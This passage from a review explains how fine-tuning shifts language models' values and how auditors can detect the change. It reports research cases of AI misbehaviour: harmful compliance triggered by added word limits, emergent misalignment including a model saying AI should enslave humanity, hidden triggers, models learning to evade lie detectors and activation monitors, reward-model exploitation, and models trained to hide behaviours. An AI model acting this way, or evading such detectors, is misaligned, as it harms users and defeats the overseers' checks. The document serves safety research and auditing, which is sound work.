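A result from the theory of belief revision shows that keeping changes small can do permanent harm. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that ranks possibilities from most to least plausible. When the learner receives a new fact, it moves the most plausible possibilities that fit the fact to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the truth, whichever possibility that is.

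The counterexample has three possibilities. To illustrate, a company's bottles might be vulnerable to sabotage only, to breakage only, or to both. The learner receives only true reports of incidents, and every kind of incident that can happen is eventually reported.

Suppose the learner ranks "both" below the other two. If both dangers are real, a report of sabotage moves "sabotage only" to the top, and a report of breakage then moves "breakage only" to the top. The learner alternates between these two forever and never reaches "both". Now suppose it ranks "both" level with or above "sabotage only". If sabotage is the only danger, every report also fits "both", so the learner never settles on "sabotage only". The same problem arises with breakage, so no starting order works for all three possibilities.

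A less cautious learner succeeds here because it strikes out every possibility that conflicts with a report, so one report of each kind leaves only "both". *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) states a general theorem that this method can learn anything that any method can learn in this setting. So can a method that moves all the possibilities that fit a new fact above all those that don't, but minimal revision can't. But striking out possibilities is risky if reports can be false, because one false report can eliminate the truth for good.

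Baccini and colleagues also show that minimal revision succeeds in some situations. One is when each possibility has a finite set of facts that fits it and no other, and the learner starts by treating all possibilities as equally plausible. Another is when there are finitely many possibilities and the learner can also receive negative facts. In the bottle story, reports that breakage does not happen would make success possible. Some of these guarantees fail when the reports may contain errors.

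The theorem doesn't apply directly to EITHER, A3 or PTR, which keep their examples and check revised rules against all of them. The learner in the theorem keeps only its current ranking, so a report of breakage can undo what it learned from a report of sabotage. Fine-tuning a model in rounds, each on new data alone, carries a similar risk even if every round makes only a small change. Developers can reduce that risk by including some of the advisor's labelled cases in every round.

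## How values shift when language models are fine-tuned

Developers of language models also write advice down, in a document called a specification, before they train on it. The Claude Constitution and the OpenAI Model Spec are well-known examples. A document can't change a model's weights by itself, so developers turn it into training material. For supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write answers that follow the specification, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. For preference training, a person or a model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. For reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

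The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, which makes them a good place to see the details. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes how Olmo 2 got its preference data. A pool of 20 language models supplied answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o graded them against a written rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. This produced 378,341 pairs. The rubric is the advice here, but Olmo 2 trained only on the pairs, so any grading errors went into training as if the rubric had called for them.

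Olmo 2 learned from its pairs through direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each pair, DPO calculates

margin = β × [ln(new / old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new / old probability of the rejected answer)]

where "old" refers to the model before this stage. Training minimises −ln σ(margin), where σ is the same logistic function that KBANN's units use, so it widens the margin, strongly at first and then more and more gently. No term in the formula stands for honesty, safety or anything else in the rubric. If the preferred answers tend to be more honest and also longer, training encourages both.

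Much of the later training has little to do with any principle. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million example answers and then 150,000 preference pairs among the material for Olmo 3. A good deal of this material is everyday chat, mathematics and instructions with exact requirements. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for mathematics, code and following instructions. All of this training changes the same weights that hold whatever the model has learned of its developer's principles.

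### Where the comparison with compiled rules breaks down

This partly resembles Shavlik's process of inserting a person's advice and then refining it on another signal, but the differences begin with insertion. Before training began, KBANN's compiled soft-drink network gave the same answers as the investor's rules on every example. A language model never matches its specification this exactly, because its training only shows it answers that someone judged to fit the specification. If the finished model breaks a principle, it may never have learned the principle, or later training may have changed what it learned. An auditor can partly separate these explanations by keeping a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved just after the stage meant to teach the principle, and giving it and the final model the same test prompts.

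A language model also has no single unit that stands for a principle, the way one unit stood for product liability. The nearest thing is a direction in the model's activations, which form a long list of numbers at each layer. Researchers can find this direction by taking the average list for one kind of answer, such as cautious ones, and subtracting the average for another, such as reckless ones. They can then measure how far any new answer lies in that direction, or push the model along it.

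A direction in a model's activations is harder to interpret than a named unit. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used a direction for valence, roughly how good or bad a state is, in the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. The direction barely changed after pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But the model's tendency to choose according to valence grew markedly during direct preference optimization (DPO), so comparing only the directions would have missed this shift.

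### What supervised fine-tuning does to a model's stances

Because weights are hard to interpret, most studies of value change rely on the model's answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints. Each model answered 550 questions that call for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The models answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers measured how much the average probability of each stance changed during a training stage, and how early in the stage it neared its highest or lowest point.

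Supervised fine-tuning changed stances a lot, and quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak after only 9 per cent of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because GPT-3.5 often gave neutral answers or refused.

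They then trained the fine-tuned models on preferences, using two popular datasets and three methods. PPO trains a separate model to predict people's preferences, then rewards the language model for answers that score well, with a KL penalty. The other two were DPO and SimPO, a simpler method that makes no comparison with an old model. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that preference training caused minimal drift or none. Their figures for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, show somewhat more movement than that:

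| Change in probability of a neutral answer | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 points | −13 points | −10 points |
| Immigration | −10 points | −12 points | −17 points |
| Climate change | −18 points | −10 points | −24 points |

Most of these nine changes are much smaller than the 38-point change from WildChat, but the largest is nearly two-thirds as large. All nine are also away from neutrality.

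The researchers think these changes were smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in the datasets mostly differ in style or tone and take similar stances. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supportive answers marked as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which had started out rare. PPO changed little in either direction, probably because of its KL penalty, since weakening the penalty allowed more drift.

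This measures coverage, so it can't show whether a model's answers still serve the same purpose. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that it counts an answer opposing an immigration policy on economic grounds the same as one opposing it on cultural grounds.

### Why safety values fell in Olmo

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through the same two stages and got what looks like a different result. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. The researchers could also predict the changes during DPO from the preference data, without training the model. They found a direction in the model's activations for each value and compared it with the difference in activations between preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers lie further in the direction of caution than the rejected ones, for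 example, training on them should make the model more cautious.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 would mean the method ordered all the changes correctly. The predicted order therefore accounts for a little over half the variation in the actual order (0.741 squared is 0.55). That is useful for a check that requires no training, but most of the change in values came from Olmo becoming less inclined to refuse requests. Sun and colleagues suspect that their method mainly detected this simpler change.

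Fine-tuning can reduce refusals by correcting a model's excessive caution about harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds, or by making it help with harmful ones, such as how to poison a neighbour. Xiao and Aranguri found a clear case of the second in Olmo 2. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them in their plain form, but complied about 7 per cent of the time when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they use harmful requests without such additions.

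The cause was in the preference data. For each training pair, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change in the model's behaviour. The pairs near the top included some in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed 30,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the whole DPO stage. Removing the pairs cut harmful answers to 2.9 per cent, and swapping their labels cut them to 1.7 per cent. Retraining the model gives much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would. The advice was right but the labels were wrong, and the remedy, as with the rules, was to correct the labels and train again.

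So the results for Olmo and those of Bhatia and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on public issues, on which the answers in their preference pairs hardly differed. In some of Olmo 2's pairs, the two answers differed sharply on whether to refuse. The experiment with opposing answers shows that DPO can change stances too when the answers in a pair disagree about them. Even the fall in neutral answers may be a mild form of what happened in Olmo, if neutrality and refusal both come from a general reluctance to commit, though nobody has tested this. Together, these results rule out a general rule that preference training leaves values alone. An auditor has to check how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

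### Models with the same score and different histories

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data directly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the share of one group's answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They then trained three models with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both in either order.

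Every combination exaggerated the majority in its training data, at least on questions that the data covered. If 70 per cent of the training answers were Democratic, the model's answers matched the Democrats' on more than 70 per cent of the questions where they matched either group's. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo these leanings in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix removed any leaning, however strong. DPO on an even mix barely changed the model's leaning, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some versions that went through GRPO could not reach balance with any mix. These results agree with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning has the stronger effect on values,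 but a later round can overwrite an earlier one. A company that fine-tunes a released model on its own example answers could therefore replace values that the original developer trained into it.

Two models with the same leaning can also differ in how easily they lose it. The next table shows how often three kinds of pressure switched a Democratic answer to the Republican one in models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training.

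| Leaning after first stage | Prompt tells the model to give the other answer | Researchers scale back the last stage's changes | Further fine-tuning on Republican answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that had switched sides resisted the prompt best, but scaling back the last stage undid more than half of their Democratic answers. Testing them only with prompts would have made them look like the most stable of the three.

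Political leanings can also spread through training data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leaning in every combination the researchers tried.

### Side effects of teaching a single value

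Developers usually want to teach a model particular values, such as honesty, without changing others. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested how well this works with 15 values and eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters. They had a language model list the values expressed by each answer in four existing preference datasets. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it, marked that answer as preferred, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. The trained models then wrote about political issues in response to 6,360 prompts.

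Training alone had a modest effect, especially on models that had already been fine-tuned. On average, a target value appeared in 1.6 per cent of the answers of Mistral's base model, which has had only pre-training, and in 10.5 per cent after DPO. For the fine-tuned version of the same model, the figure rose only from 2.8 to 4.5 per cent. Adding an instruction to express the value raised it to 48.8 per cent, but the instruction produced 42.9 per cent even without DPO.

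Teaching a model one value also shifted related values. Models taught creativity also expressed innovation, and those taught honesty expressed respect and transparency. Models taught legality, honesty or empathy refused more harmful requests, while those taught deception or violence refused fewer. Unexpectedly, teaching creativity reduced refusals more than teaching either deception or violence did. Each of the 15 values also made models more validating towards users, an effect few developers would intend when teaching a value like privacy.

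Arora and colleagues compared refusals and validation in models that had both the training and the instruction with those in models that had neither, so the side effects may come partly from the instruction. The training sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, so violence may have had a weaker effect because there was less to learn from. When people checked the labels, they agreed that the preferred answer expressed empathy in only 38 per cent of the cases they saw, against 84 per cent for honesty. The side effects look real, but it is too early to say that teaching creativity is more dangerous than teaching deception.

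### Narrow training with broad effects

The most dramatic side effects come from training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

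In one of their controls, the user in the training examples deliberately asked for insecure code, and the broad change did not appear, as a referee noted in the published *Peer Review File*. The code was insecure in both versions, so the change seems to have depended on both the answers and what the examples implied about whoever wrote them. A developer who checks only whether each training answer is acceptable could overlook what the examples imply about the writer.

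Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites versions that used harmful advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then pushed the model's activations towards honesty, which raised the honesty score to between 74.6 and 79.4 per cent, depending on the technique. That was well above the original score, but 20.8 to 24.2 per cent of answers were still misaligned, so a good result on one value is poor evidence that a repair has restored the others.

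The effect is far from universal, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs, mostly at the largest sizes. The subject of the training data also seems to matter. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model every two training steps. When trained on bad medical data, the model began making up more facts and shortly afterwards, within the first 3 to 4 per cent of training, started giving malicious answers. When trained on bad mathematics data, it also made up facts but gave almost no malicious answers.

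Some of the evidence may also reflect superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to such features. Earlier work had reported that a little good data could quickly reverse the misalignment, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length. A misaligned model whose score recovers quickly after corrective training may therefore have changed less than the score suggests.

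Researchers don't yet know why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rival explanations have been tested on different models and data, so the results don't show which is right. It also cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict which ones it would answer worse afterward. If this works more widely, auditors could use it to choose their test questions.

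*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. The methods reduced the bad behaviour, but certain contexts, including harmless prompts, still triggered some of it. Training can also create triggers that appear nowhere in the data. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When a prompt told the model that the year was 1984, as in the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Filtering out harmful examples would not have prevented this, because the training goals were benevolent.

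### Whether selection hides drift

Developers test models after each round of changes and keep the versions that pass. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the worry that this process selects for misalignment the tests can't detect. They call this worry the Alignment Drift Hypothesis: after enough changes, an aligned system will generally become misaligned, even if developers select for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests.

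Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose each round of changes makes 2 per cent of aligned models misaligned, the tests catch nine in ten of those, and developers replace those caught with aligned models. The missed cases accumulate, so after 100 rounds about 18 per cent of the models are misaligned, and all of the misaligned models pass the tests.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a more realistic version with 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted. The tests soon removed many of the fast-drifting agents, and their replacements resembled the agents that remained. Drift therefore slowed, and the share of aligned agents fell with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it dropped about as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. If slow-drifting agents are rare at the start, a lot of undetectable misalignment can build up before selection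 makes them common.

A second simulation modeled detectors that use a model's internal activations. Training a model to pass such a detector can improve the model's alignment or make the detector less reliable, and in the simulation it did some of both. Even random false alarms led the model to learn to suppress the detector. But when Clymer and colleagues assumed that fooling the detector also made the model worse at its work, alignment no longer fell to zero. One reader argued that developers should therefore look for detectors that a model can evade only by losing some ability.

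Clymer and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the hypothesis. It relies on alignment being a rare, specific condition that random changes tend to destroy. But misalignment that passes every test is also rare and specific, so there must be some reason models would drift towards it. One possible reason is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. For this to explain the drift, the weight settings that produce hidden misalignment must far outnumber those that produce alignment, training must be able to move between the two without a loss of performance, and long training must tend to end up in the larger region. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

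The direct evidence is mixed. Some studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training to be harmless or honest, and its written reasoning still looked mostly benign. In another experiment, two models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and tested with dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves. The Llama model hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which fits neither steady drift nor stability.

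Another reader questioned whether random damage would produce hidden goals. If further training breaks what fine-tuning taught, the model should fall back towards its behaviour after pre-training, which would be erratic but not scheming. And if rewards for finishing tasks teach a model to cheat, that is an ordinary result of training on the wrong goal, and drift isn't needed to explain it. The reader also doubted the hypothesis's assumption that developers start with a properly aligned model and only need to preserve it.

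Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for the language models they considered, none of them newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. They leave open whether it will hold for more capable models. There is better support for the weaker claim that a fixed set of tests gradually stops being a good guide once developers use it to choose between models. Olmo 2 complies with harmful requests that end in a word limit, which shows that a model without any hidden goal can still have a fault that standard tests miss. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of both training and selection, and replace those tests once anyone has changed the model because it failed them.

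## Finding out what principles a fine-tuned model follows

Nobody can extract a full set of readable rules from a language model the way MofN did from the promoter network. To compare a fine-tuned model with its specification, an auditor can test its behaviour against each clause, infer its priorities from its choices, ask the model about itself, or compare its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Each check is most useful when run on both the final model and the checkpoint saved before the later fine-tuning.

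### Testing behaviour clause by clause

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more inclined to flatter users, contrary to OpenAI's specification. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *SpecEval* to argue that outsiders should test whether models follow their developers' documents. Their method splits a specification into single statements. For each one, a language model generates situations where that statement would matter, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and writes prompts based on those situations. The model under test answers the prompts, and a judge model assesses whether each answer complies.

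Researchers tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With each developer's own model as the judge, compliance was 82 per cent for Anthropic, 76 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Google. The researchers chose prompts meant to draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure compliance in ordinary use. With only 20 prompts per statement, a model that passes them all could still fail up to 14 per cent of similar prompts, at 95 per cent confidence. On its alignment blog, OpenAI admits a similar limit in its own tests, which cover every text-only part of its specification but give only a "low-resolution view". Some clauses may have no test at all. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that the published safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex discusses actions that destroy data, but doesn't clearly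 evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should.

Behaviour on invented prompts can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models on nine public evaluations, each divided into conditions. In one evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the measured rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The researchers then generated new scenarios from a description of each condition and tested the models on them. On average, the rates in the new scenarios correlated only 0.14 with the original rates. The average behaviour of *other* models in the original conditions was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. The new scenarios predicted the original rates well for only one evaluation, on misconduct by AI agents, where the correlation was 0.56. An auditor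 who writes prompts from the text of a clause may therefore learn little about which situations will lead the model to break it.

The judge's reading of a clause can also hide that a model no longer serves the clause's purpose. OpenAI's clause on imminent harm requires a model to try to prevent the harm, but also to include a disclaimer and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges gave several models failing grades for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR would have helped the person in danger. If fine-tuning stopped a model from explaining CPR, its score on this clause could rise.

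Some failures come from the specification itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph guaranteeing, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve a company's IT costs. On the questions where five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed a check against OpenAI's specification 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. Many of these failures involved clauses that are ambiguous or contradict each other. The three models used as judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, so a small change in a model's score on a vague clause may reflect the judging rather than the model's behaviour.

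A high score doesn't show that a clause has any effect either. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) separates the two for clauses that a developer puts in the prompt:

effect of a clause = pass rate with the clause − pass rate with neutral text in its place

An auditor can make a similar comparison for training by testing a version of the model from before the stage that taught the principle. Suppose that version passes 94 per cent of the tests, and the version from just after that stage passes 95 per cent. If the model still passes 95 per cent after further fine-tuning, that is only weak evidence that it kept the principle, because it would have passed nearly as many tests without learning the principle at all.

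### Ranking values by a model's choices

Choices can reveal priorities that no clause mentions. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank items from head-to-head contests, gives each value a score and predicts:

probability that A wins over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function again. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73, a difference of 2 gives 88 and a difference of 3 gives 95. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so anyone comparing rankings fitted before and after fine-tuning should compare the gaps between scores, not the scores themselves.

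*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 43,960 of the questions from Zhang and colleagues, which cover 3,302 values. In one question, a volunteer on a police case asks how to recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and told the user to contact the cybercrime unit. A grader gave this answer 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so legal justice won that comparison. An extra term in the statistical model accounts for questions whose phrasing favours one of the values.

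To see how well the rankings predict new choices, the researchers fitted them on 90 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, 50 times. Guessing would pick the winner 50 per cent of the time. The rankings predicted it 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 62.6 per cent for o3 and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini.

The low figures have several possible explanations. A model's priorities may depend on the situation, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes they are fixed. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, so many of the scores are imprecise. The grades are also noisy. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. The ratings changed sign between models 48 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent when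 the models ranked texts against each other.

Hua and colleagues also tested 20 pairs of values in longer conversations, using four models whose choices were fairly predictable. The rankings again predicted the models' choices better than chance, especially when the two values' scores were far apart. Grok-4's scores for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differ by 7.10, which implies that the model should favour craft more than 99.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's scores differ by only 1.73, which implies 85 per cent, and the rankings predicted its behaviour less well.

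Rankings of a model's values seem to miss its firm rules. When the researchers rewrote borderline requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highest, refusals generally didn't fall. The researchers suggest that training can instil something like hard rules that override other values. If so, fine-tuning could remove a rule against helping with a crime and leave the ranking of ordinary values almost unchanged. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, found that prompts alone can also shift the ranking, more so in large models than in small ones. An auditor should therefore give the original and fine-tuned versions of a model identical prompts.

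### Writing principles that explain the choices

A table of 3,302 scores is hard to compare with a specification. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead turns a set of choices into a short list of principles in ordinary language. The choices come from annotators, who labelled preference pairs like those used for DPO.

1. **Generate.** A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
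2. **Cluster.** The program groups principles that are close in meaning.
3. **Sample.** It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the annotator's choice.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10 per cent of the pairs, then keeps the few with the most correct votes after subtracting the wrong ones.

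To check the list, the researchers have a language model use it to judge pairs of answers, then count how often its choices match those in the dataset. In one experiment, they reversed every preference in a dataset and derived principles from 65 pairs. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed preferences 66 per cent of the time with the principles and 27 per cent without them. With the original preferences, the principles made little difference, because GPT-4o already judged much as the annotators did. An auditor should therefore measure agreement with and without the list, because a model that already agrees with the annotators may make poor principles look good.

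The method can reveal principles that nobody would put in a specification. In two large datasets, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched annotators' choices in about 57 per cent of the cases where it applied. Annotators may have preferred longer answers because they often contain more information. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that matching the choices doesn't prove a principle caused them, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well. Wogulis had the same problem with revised theories that gave accurate results but were still wrong.

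An auditor could run these steps on a model's own choices before and after fine-tuning, though Findeis and colleagues tested them on preference datasets rather than on changes in a model. The 10 per cent filter would discard a principle about a rare emergency, just as PTR's default confidences did little to protect a rule about sabotage. The auditor would have to run the method on emergencies alone to find such a principle.

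### Asking the model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without ever describing it, and found that the models could then describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, training models to take risky bets, to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation so that the other person said a target word. They then asked the models questions such as whether they write secure or insecure code. With a very small addition to the model's weights, 100 per cent of answers showed awareness of the behaviour for bets, 85 per cent for code, and 66 and 56 per cent for two target words. The internal directions behind the reports on bets and code were almost unrelated, so an accurate report about one change is little evidence that a report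 about another will be accurate.

Self-reports can also track a larger shift in values. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made GPT-4.1 models harmful by training them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then partly repaired them with correct examples. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. But the self-reports overstated the repair. In the trivia models, self-rated harm fell 77 per cent, from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harm fell 39 per cent, from 0.71 to 0.43. The measured figure uses the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so the two scales aren't directly comparable. Even so, an auditor who relied on self-reports would have missed a lot of remaining harm, especially in the smaller models.

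Models' reports about their ordinary behaviour are much less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do things such as giving in to a user who disagrees. The answers had an average correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual rates. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at 0.35. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. Contreras (2026) also found, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, that questionnaire answers barely tracked people's ratings of the models' behaviour,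 with an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was higher for length, at 0.40.

These results fit together if fine-tuning on one strong tendency also changes how a model describes itself, while ordinary self-descriptions come from general knowledge of AI assistants. If so, asking a model about itself might detect a large shift without showing where it applies. Researchers still disagree over whether models have any special access to their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also improved self-reports through training, but concluded from tests across models that the gains aren't direct evidence of such access. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe itself also changed the behaviour the model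 was supposed to describe, which is another problem for an auditor.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of weights, called an adapter, that an auditor attaches to a fine-tuned model only when questioning it. They gave many copies of a model known behaviours and trained one adapter to make every copy describe its own. They tested it on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to confess them. An automated investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool.

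The adapter is less good at finding the reason for a behaviour. One model had learned 52 habits that exploit a reward model's preferences. Its answers disclosed 16 of these habits with the adapter and two without it, but never gave scoring well with the reward model as the reason. The adapter also produced false alarms, including claims of deliberate underperformance in 15.8 per cent of answers from models that had no such behaviour.

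### Comparing internal activity before and after

An auditor can also run the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtract one set of activations from the other. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this kind of comparison model diffing. Raw differences are hard to read, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each difference as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that is much more active after fine-tuning suggests what has changed.

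It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused the difference, because a new feature might come from the text used in the comparison instead of the new weights. The survey describes a remedy that starts with a dictionary for the original model and retrains it in stages: on the original model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and then on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Researchers can then see whether a feature changed with the data or with the model.

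Narrow fine-tuning is the easiest case. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) states its main finding in its title, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) develops a method for the same setting that uses a single dictionary shared by both models. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced almost all the effect of their fine-tuning by adding one fixed direction to the model's activations. Ordinary training on millions of varied examples is unlikely to leave such a simple trace.

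*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to describe in words how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's. It uses a system trained to describe single activations of the original model. This works only if subtracting one activation from another also subtracts their meanings, and if the system can handle activations from the fine-tuned model. The paper tests both conditions before comparing the models.

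There is little evidence on how well these comparisons predict behaviour in new cases. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, an investigator identified the hidden behaviour 44 per cent of the time with the best tool based on internal activity, and more often with the best tools that used only the model's answers. Naming a behaviour is also easier than predicting how often it will occur. And a feature can stay the same while its influence grows, as the direction for valence did in Olmo 2. To detect that, the auditor can strengthen or weaken the feature in both versions of the model and compare the effects.

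### Recognised tests and less revealing reasoning

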